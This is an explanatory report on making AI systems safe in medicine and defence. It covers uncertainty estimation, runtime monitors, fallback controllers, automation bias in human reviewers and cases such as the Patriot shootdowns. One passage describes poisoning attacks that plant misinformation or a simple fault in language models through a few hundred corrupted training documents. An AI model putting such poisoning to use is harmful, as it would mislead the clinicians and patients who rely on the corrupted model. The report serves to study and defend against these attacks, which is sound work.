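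Hospitals are vulnerable in a different way, because scans travel over internal networks. In 2019, Israeli researchers altered CT scans to add or remove signs of lung cancer. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with false tumours. Digital signatures would let a hospital detect changes made to a scan after it left the scanner.

Poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data. Language models are vulnerable because much of their training text comes from websites that anyone can edit or create. In a study published in January 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A hospital that chose a model by those scores would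 not have detected the poisoning.

The increase is modest and the models were small by current standards, but larger models may not be safer. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred poisoned documents could plant a simple fault in models of very different sizes, so the number of documents mattered more than their share of the data.

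Alber's team also built a defence, which checks a model's medical statements against a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. Such a check works because medicine has a large body of published facts. Armed forces have no equivalent reference for what an enemy vehicle will look like next month. If they train models on battlefield video, an enemy who knows this can also stage misleading scenes.

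### Knowing when to doubt an output

None of these failures need cause harm if the system can detect its own uncertainty. Lyudmila Mihaylova, an engineer at Sheffield, argued at the 2021 conference that systems should take account of the limits of their data, models and surroundings. The confidence scores that most classifiers produce are a poor measure of uncertainty, as the Air Force found with its missile detector. Developers can instead train several models and measure how much their answers differ. Wide disagreement is a good reason for the system to stop, but agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

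Split conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee. Suppose a model gives a probability to each of five disease grades for a retinal image. The hospital sets aside 99 images with known grades that were not used in training. Each image's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct grade, so a high score means a poor prediction.

The hospital will accept leaving out the correct grade for 10% of new patients. It puts the 99 scores in order, from smallest to largest, and uses the score in position *k* as its threshold:

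*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

Here *n* is the number of calibration images, *α* is the error allowance and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new patient, the software lists every grade whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest. If that threshold is 0.7, the software lists each grade with a probability of at least 0.3. A clear image might give one grade and a blurred image two or three, so the hospital could refer any patient with more than one listed grade to a specialist.

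The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score, calculated for her true grade, together with the 99 calibration scores. If she comes from the same population as the calibration patients, her score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes her true grade. Tied scores can only increase this chance. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives longer, less useful lists.

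The guarantee is an average, though. An unlucky choice of 99 images can make the threshold too low, and the true rate of correct lists for any one set of images will usually be between 83% and 95%. Even if the overall rate is exactly 90%, it could be 95% for most patients and 60% for a small group with a rare condition. To correct this, a hospital needs enough calibration images from that group to set a separate threshold for it.

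The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take each place. With images from an unfamiliar scanner, the model might give the correct grade a lower probability, which would raise the scores. Suppose one in five patients now has images from a scanner for which the list omits the correct grade half the time. The overall success rate falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Users would not see this drop on the screen, because the software keeps producing lists with the old threshold.

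The remedy is to collect new calibration images whenever the scanner changes, and 99 images is a small number to collect. Some versions of the method instead adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive. Both approaches suit a clinic where specialists soon confirm the diagnosis, and they would also suit engine maintenance. They would not suit a targeting aid, because its users seldom learn the right answer and face an opponent who will try to look unlike the calibration examples.

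### A simple controller behind a complex one

A warning may come too late when an aircraft is two seconds from the ground, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system as it runs and intervenes when it is about to break a limit. In the Simplex architecture, a complex primary controller runs the system until the monitor switches control to a simple, thoroughly verified backup. The simple filter that the AI Clinician lacked would be a medical monitor of this kind, with the doctor's judgement as the backup.

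The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car approaching a wall. The car has not broken any rule until it hits the wall, but long before that it may be going too fast to stop. If *v* is its speed, *a* its strongest braking and *d* the distance to the wall, the car is safe only while

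*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second needs 60 metres to stop. The monitor does not need to intervene at 70 metres, but at 59 metres the car cannot stop in time even if the brakes work perfectly. No short formula exists for an aircraft over mountains, so the monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present position and checks that it would still work.

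This arrangement reduces what engineers have to prove. Commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule for clean trials, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this for a neural network. Engineers can instead analyse a simple monitor and backup mathematically, and they need not repeat the analysis whenever the network changes. But the proof depends on how accurately they have modelled the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor adds parts that can fail or be attacked, and they advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

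Verifying the backup can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) drops the requirement that either controller be correct. The monitor accepts a command only if it has a complete sequence of further commands that would keep the system safe. In simulations of several F-16s, the researchers combined two controllers that could each cause a collision into a system that avoided collisions. With this design, the monitor and its predictions must be verified instead of the controllers.

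Switching abruptly to the backup can also spoil a manoeuvre that was nearly safe. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead blend the pilot's commands with the backup's. The pilot has full control far from a limit, and the backup's share grows from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches it. The team tested this on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the AI dogfights, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position, and the aircraft stayed within all of them. Fourteen tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, and the paper reports no flights with an AI pilot under the same supervision.

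### Fighter aircraft and insulin pumps

Two monitors have been in use for years. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on American F-16s since 2014. An automated insulin delivery system, which people with diabetes wear every day, connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. It is the primary controller as well as the monitor, but like Auto GCAS, it must act in time.

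| | Auto GCAS | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The aircraft's position and motion, which it compares with a stored terrain map | Glucose in the fluid under the skin, usually every five minutes |
| When it intervenes | Less than 1.5 seconds before a recovery would be too late | When it forecasts that glucose will leave the target range, often 30 minutes ahead |
| What it does | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g | Reduces, stops or increases the flow of insulin |
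| What is left if it fails | The pilot | A preset flow of insulin, then injections by the user |

The difference in timing follows from how quickly each intervention works. An F-16 responds to its controls almost at once, so Auto GCAS can intervene late. Insulin goes on lowering glucose for hours, and a pump cannot remove it, so the pump has to act early on an uncertain forecast. If glucose is already dangerously low, stopping the insulin will not raise it fast enough, and the user has to eat sugar.

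Auto GCAS waits to intervene because pilots would not have accepted it otherwise. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The system's designers used the results to set the 1.5-second limit, so that it intervenes only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. They ranked "do no harm" first among the requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection against collisions.

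Auto GCAS has clearly saved lives. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio when the system pulled the aircraft up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Counting each save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which was easy with the unconscious student but may be harder in other cases.

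Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights in development tests without a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 0.2% under the conditions tested. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its record therefore supports putting a simple monitor around a neural network, but is not evidence about the network itself.

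Researchers have tested automated insulin delivery in randomised trials, which provide much better evidence of benefit. In a six-month trial published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either an automated system or a sensor and an ordinary pump. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. In a 2025 trial of 319 people with type 2 diabetes, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% with participants' usual insulin treatment. Time in range doesn't directly show whether the systems save lives, but researchers can measure it for every participant every day, whereas the Air Force has to wait for a near-crash to record an outcome.

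Both systems have failed through parts they share with what they protect. An F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off in 2023, and Air & Space Forces Magazine lists Auto GCAS among the systems that failed within the next 30 seconds. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. The app was meant for convenience, but its repeated connections drained the insulin pump's battery, so the pump could shut down unexpectedly, disabling both the main controller and the preset fallback. The company had received 224 reports of injury.

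Sensors can also give false measurements. Abbott warned in November 2025 that about three million glucose sensors might read too low, and said it had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths potentially linked to the fault. These figures include people who wore the sensors without an automated pump. A false low reading can cause an automated pump to withhold insulin from someone who may already need more. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours, so stopping the pump is safe only for a while.

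Auto GCAS stops working if it detects a fault in a system it needs, so that it cannot fly the aircraft into the ground using bad navigation data. This is sensible, but it can remove the protection when the pilot is most confused. The Torch's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes how a pilot lost his main flight and navigation instruments in thick cloud. He relied on a standby instrument that contradicted the others, and he became disoriented. Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation, so it would probably not have been available.

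Aircraft designers could learn from the pump's intermediate fallback. When its sensor drops out, the pump returns to a preset flow, which is worse than automatic control but much better than none. An aircraft that lost its terrain map could keep a cruder protection, such as a minimum altitude measured by radar. Pump makers could copy the Air Force's ranking of requirements. "Do no harm" would have been a good test for the iPhone app, since no convenience justified a risk to the pump's battery.

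### When no state is safe

A backup must be able to put the machine into a safe state. In examples from Hobbs and colleagues, a car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids its neighbours. They chose these states because the machine can maintain them without hitting anything. In war, however, an aircraft circling over an air-defence battery is an easy target, and a stationary vehicle is easier to hit than a moving one.

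Sometimes a failure leaves no safe state to fall back to. In December 2025, two compressor blades broke inside the engine of an F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team. The aircraft lost thrust at low altitude, so pulling up would not have helped. The pilot ejected about four minutes later with minor injuries, according to Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026). The fallback saved the pilot but sacrificed the aircraft, which cost $33.4 million. Putting the pilot before the aircraft is uncontroversial, but the fallback worked partly because the aircraft came down in a sparsely populated part of California. Over a city, protecting the pilot could have endangered other people.

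In some situations a monitor has no safe state to fall back on, so people have to rank the possible harms in advance and write the ranking into the specification. For an attack drone that loses contact with its operator, the best fallback is usually not to fire. But if a system that defends a base against missiles holds fire, the people inside may die, and if it fires, it may bring down a friendly aircraft. The right choice could change with the amount of civilian air traffic, and the commander should make it before the system is switched on, because there will be no time afterwards.

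Surgery has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Stopping is probably the right response when a robot is holding a needle over the skin, but if it stops after cutting an artery it has not properly clipped, the patient bleeds. The usual fallback is for the surgeon to take over, perhaps by opening the patient up, which works only if a surgeon is ready and can reach the artery quickly.

What Hobbs and colleagues call viability would help here. It requires every action to leave at least one safe action available afterwards. The robot that clips and cuts the gallbladder's artery would have to check the clips, the instruments and the surgeon's readiness before the cut, while the artery is still intact and the robot can safely wait. Surgeons already do much of this from habit, but designers would have to mark each irreversible step in the robot's program and specify what must be true before it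 begins. A medical evacuation drone could use the same rule at the point where it no longer has enough fuel to turn back.

### Swarms

A swarm handles failure differently, by having spare robots. At the 2021 conference, Sabine Hauert of Bristol and Mohammad Divband Soorati of Southampton both said that a swarm can keep working when some members fail. It has no central controller that could fail, and adding or losing a few robots makes little difference to its performance.

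This robustness depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a search needs at least 15 of 20 drones. If each drone independently has a 10% chance of failing, the search succeeds 98.9% of the time. If there is instead a 10% chance that a jammer disables all 20 at once, the search succeeds only 90% of the time, and the spare drones don't help. Drones with the same software, map and radio link are also likely to have the same faults. Giving some of them a different way of navigating would probably add more resilience than buying another 20.

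Communication between drones in a swarm is an obvious target for attackers. The TAS-S researchers developed a defence that generates encryption keys from the physics of the drones' motion, so the swarm does not have to rely on keys distributed beforehand.

A swarm is much harder for one person to understand or direct. Each robot reacts mainly to its neighbours, so no robot has an overall view, and an operator watching 50 video feeds will not have one either. Partly for this reason, a human guides the drones that search a disaster area in Soorati's project. The researchers also planned to compress the data to fit the limited radio links. Soorati acknowledged that it is not always clear when people can trust the swarm to act by itself.

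Runtime monitors can relieve the operator of some of this work. The Robotarium, a laboratory described by Hobbs and colleagues, lets outsiders remotely run their own programs on a group of small robots. Checking every program beforehand would take too long, so a safety filter changes the robots' movements only as much as needed to prevent collisions. Armed forces could add a boundary that no drone may cross, which a person can understand and adjust without following each drone. But a swarm can avoid collisions and stay inside the boundary while searching the wrong valley, and no individual drone's monitor would detect that.

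Medicine may face a harder version of this problem. Hauert also described designing swarms of nanoparticles to treat cancer. The particles' size, shape and charge determine where they go in the body. Losing some particles would hardly matter, but a doctor could not steer the rest one by one or call them back. Doctors would therefore have to build the limits into the particles before injecting them, for example by using a material that breaks down after a set time.

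## Human supervision of automated decisions

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person. The AI Clinician leaves the dose to a doctor, Athena AI leaves the attack to a commander, and Auto GCAS leaves the aircraft to the pilot when it detects a fault in its own data. A runtime monitor can enforce a specified limit, but a plausible wrong diagnosis breaks no limit, so the only remaining protection may be a person who notices the error. In experiments, people have missed such errors often enough that the claim "a doctor checks the output" needs evidence.

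### What a supervisor needs

To catch a machine's error, a supervisor needs information that does not come from the machine, enough time to use it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to overrule the machine. She also needs a reason to doubt a particular output, because nobody can investigate every one.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes a fictional case that shows how quickly a supervisor's position can weaken. A drone operator several kilometres behind the front has to stop armoured vehicles advancing on her battalion. If jamming cuts the radio link, her drone can finish the attack by itself, but its software cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles. At first she is in a fairly good position. A teammate watches the area through a second aircraft, and the drone's interface prompts her to confirm both the autonomous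 mode and the target. She also has reasons to doubt the software, because the vehicles are moving fast and throwing up dust. But this is only her third time using it in the field, and the vehicles are getting closer.

She confirms the attack, and the video cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the target. From then on she cannot see what the drone is doing or abort the attack. She learns only from her teammate that it hit the right vehicle.

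The agency's working group calls this arrangement "human-before-the-loop", because people have to settle the rules before the link fails. It suggests that the interface should estimate the drone's chance of success in current conditions. That would help only if the estimate were reliable, and the Air Force's missile detector was far too confident. The working group also wants operators to know whether a drone that loses its target will search for it again or look for another. This is probably the most important thing to know, because a drone that looks for another target is choosing whom to attack.

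### What a check is worth

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases. If reviewers catch and correct 60% of its errors, 2% of all cases still end in an error. If they catch only 20%, 4% do, and the review has achieved very little.

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own by overruling correct answers. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct and *f* the share of its correct answers that they change to wrong ones, the final error rate is

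*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table applies this to the system that is wrong in 5% of cases.

| Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 3% | 2.0% | 2.85% | 4.85% |
| 20% | 3% | 4.0% | 2.85% | 6.85% |

If a system is right about 95% of the time, reviewers who correct 60% of its errors but make 3% of its correct answers wrong leave its accuracy almost unchanged. Reviewers who correct only 20% of the errors, with the same 3% rate, make it less accurate. The more accurate the system, the lower that rate must be for review to help, because there are more correct answers to make wrong and fewer errors to correct.

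People are also more likely to miss things that seldom occur. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer whose software is nearly always right is similarly looking for something rare. Most of the experiments below used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so they may overstate both how much harm reviewers let through and how alert reviewers are in ordinary work.

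### Radiologists and wrong advice

Radiologists use the BI-RADS scale to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

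| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

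The experiment compared how radiologists graded mammograms when given right and wrong suggestions, but they did not also grade the mammograms unaided. Part of the gap between the two conditions may therefore reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice. The radiologists' answers also did not affect any patient's treatment.

The middle column matters as much as the last one. Even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong grade to about 18% of the mammograms for which they had been shown the right one. With their figures, the formula gives an error rate of 19.5% after review for a system that is wrong in 5% of cases. This overstates the danger, since neighbouring grades can lead to the same care. But a hospital could easily miss the errors its radiologists add if it counts only the ones they catch.

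Very experienced readers were less influenced by the software's mistakes in a study of scans for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries of the brain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software had marked an aneurysm that was not there. For very experienced readers, the number was 19 in both cases. The study had only nine readers, so this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

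Software can also mislead by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, again with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The typical reader found 71% of these when working alone and 39% with the tool.

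The tool's false alarms did much less harm than its misses. On normal mammograms where it had marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which six of the ten readers flagged a healthy woman when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A radiologist can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but when the tool misses something, she has no mark to check. The protected-site aid discussed earlier has the same weakness.

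The researchers tracked the readers' eyes to see why they missed more cancers. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, describes this result in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as a contraction of the visual search, which seems too strong for such a small change. The change is unlikely to account for most of the extra missed cancers, and some readers may have seen the tumour but decided that the software was probably right not to flag it.

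The readers always worked without AI first, and almost a quarter of the cases were cancers the software had missed. Such cancers are rare in ordinary screening, which probably explains why interval cancers did not rise appreciably in the MASAI trial, even though its radiologists also saw the software's scores and marks.

### Explanations that do not protect

Developers often propose to solve the problem by showing how the software reached its answer. For images, this usually means a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the result. A doctor who sees that the heatmap highlights the wrong area should, in theory, reject the software's advice.

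Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this theory on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see none, according to The Hospitalist.

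Some of the predictions came from models the team had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmap for such a model might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and unrelated to pneumonia.

Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations. In the 2023 paper, the drop with explanations is 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

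In a study led by Pesapane, radiologists followed fewer of an AI's false grades when they also saw heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI and finally with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the radiologists saw a false grade before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

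Among Pesapane's readers, the least experienced improved the most, with a drop from 41.7% to 20.0%, so specialists' ability to interpret heatmaps may not explain why heatmaps seemed to help radiologists but not general hospital staff. The improvement may also reflect practice, because the heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were seeing every mammogram for the third time, and the gap of at least a month between readings may not have removed that effect.

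Larger groups have not shown the same benefit, so the popularity of heatmaps with doctors is a weak reason to buy them. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy was 87.7% with AI alone and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% got worse.

### Doctors with language models

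A radiologist can check a mark that software has made on a mammogram by looking at the image again. Checking a diagnosis from a language model takes longer because the doctor has to repeat much of the reasoning. The doctor may therefore follow bad advice, or ignore good advice because she cannot tell that it is good.

The second problem was prominent in early research. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked on written cases. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Written cases suit a language model because someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts, but the doctors still gained little from using a tool that far outscored them.

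Results since then have been mixed. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later trial in which clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it after forming their own. The AI alone scored 87%. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that a European-approved model for medical diagnosis saved doctors time on each rheumatology case but did not make them more accurate. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

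*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that tested how bad advice affects doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

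Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Half the altered set was error-free, so if performance on those cases was unchanged, scores on the affected cases would have fallen by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

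The training did not make the doctors in this trial safe from bad advice. Without it they might have done even worse, but the trial could not test this because every participant had received the training.

### Losing the skill to check

A supervisor who relies on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors while it is running. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors in one randomised trial of 685 patients found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not.

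A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

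The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had stopped looking as hard, but the study's design does not rule out others. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients in the later period may have been healthier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. Venet Osmani, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

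Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients whose colonoscopies did use the software, a lower rate than before the software arrived. If the tool works as well as the randomised trials suggest, something else had probably made adenomas harder to find. A loss of skill remains plausible, but this study cannot show how much of the drop it caused.

A hospital could test whether relying on software weakens doctors' own skills by switching it off on randomly chosen days and comparing doctors who use it often with those who seldom do. Armed forces already have a reason to practise without their machines, because an enemy will try to jam them. They could measure the same effect by timing how fast crews identify aircraft or find their position without help, before and after a new aid arrives.

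### The team around the machine

One person seldom has all the information, so supervision also depends on how well a team communicates. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments inside the patient, while nurses and an anaesthetist watch the patient directly. The team relies on loudspeakers and a video image of the inside of the patient's body. A nurse who sees a robot arm pressing on the patient has to describe it clearly enough for the surgeon to understand without looking up.

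Naiseh and colleagues summarise a planned study of such teams that Sylvaine Tuncer, a sociologist at King's College London, presented at the 2021 conference. The researchers intended to interview patients and staff, film operations and run "breaching experiments", in which they would simulate an operation and make the robot fail partway through. Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots, was an industrial partner in the wider project. The conference report describes only the plan, so it provides no evidence of how well such teams communicate.

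The breaching experiment is the most useful part of the plan. Interviews can show whether staff trust the robot, but a simulated failure shows whether the anaesthetist notices it, whether the surgeon hears the warning and how long the team takes to remove the instruments. Military crews could use the same method, but the experimenter should also cut the radio, because a crew may lose contact just when it has to make its most important decision.

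### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams.

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by how they fly. According to the British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, the system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in use around the world. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

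A friendly aircraft can protect itself with an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which replies to coded radio signals. The Tornado sent no reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had probably failed and that the crew had received no warning of this.

The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but little of the time, information or relevant training they needed to supervise the system. They had about a minute to decide. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, and they lacked the fullest available picture of the airspace. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or false alarms. The missile on their screen appeared to be heading for them, which gave them a strong reason to accept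 the system's classification. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Investigators at US Central Command found that the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its study of Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very low rate of misidentification will eventually kill a friendly crew, which is the base-rate problem described earlier. The board also found that IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war, so the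 failure should not have been a surprise.

Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that hesitated would die, so they made the system largely automatic, and crews learned to trust it. The board recommended more involvement by operators, which suited the war in Iraq, but operators would have little time to intervene in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles. A commander may need to change how much the crew intervenes from day to day, depending on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air.

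Giving people more control can also lead to deaths. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter diving to attack. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending.

### Who trusts a machine too much

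Accidents cannot show how common over-trust is, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew was right to believe its screen. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn instead ran an experiment in which they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after seeing a suggestion attributed to either a human analyst or an AI.

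People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, those who take a short introductory course could be more dangerous supervisors than those who take none.

That assumption is doubtful, because the participants were members of the public who answered questions on a screen. They had no military training, no commander and no consequences to fear if they answered wrongly. The finding also comes from comparing people who already knew different amounts about AI, and such people differ in other ways too. To measure the effect of a course, an army would have to give it to randomly chosen soldiers.

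### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegations about weak supervision concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters.

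The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found the system right in about 90% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. These could include a man with the same name as a militant, or a man given a militant's old phone. Checking that the target was male would catch neither mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

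The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or its records. Both accounts may also be partly true, because an army can require independent examination and still have officers who ignore the rule under pressure. Neither account gives the most informative figure, the number of suggested targets that reviewers rejected. If the system was wrong one time in ten and reviewers rejected almost none of its suggestions, they were not examining targets in any useful sense. The military could publish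 that figure without revealing how the system works.

### What makes human control meaningful

Few people would say that an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds controls the decision, even though he is in the loop. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to express this distinction in the debate on autonomous weapons. It requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a system to be responsible for what it does. The United States has avoided the phrase, and its Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

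In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly, with two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts, so that a weapon would hold fire if the target surrendered. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the result. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so an automated insulin pump that adjusts doses on its own can satisfy both.

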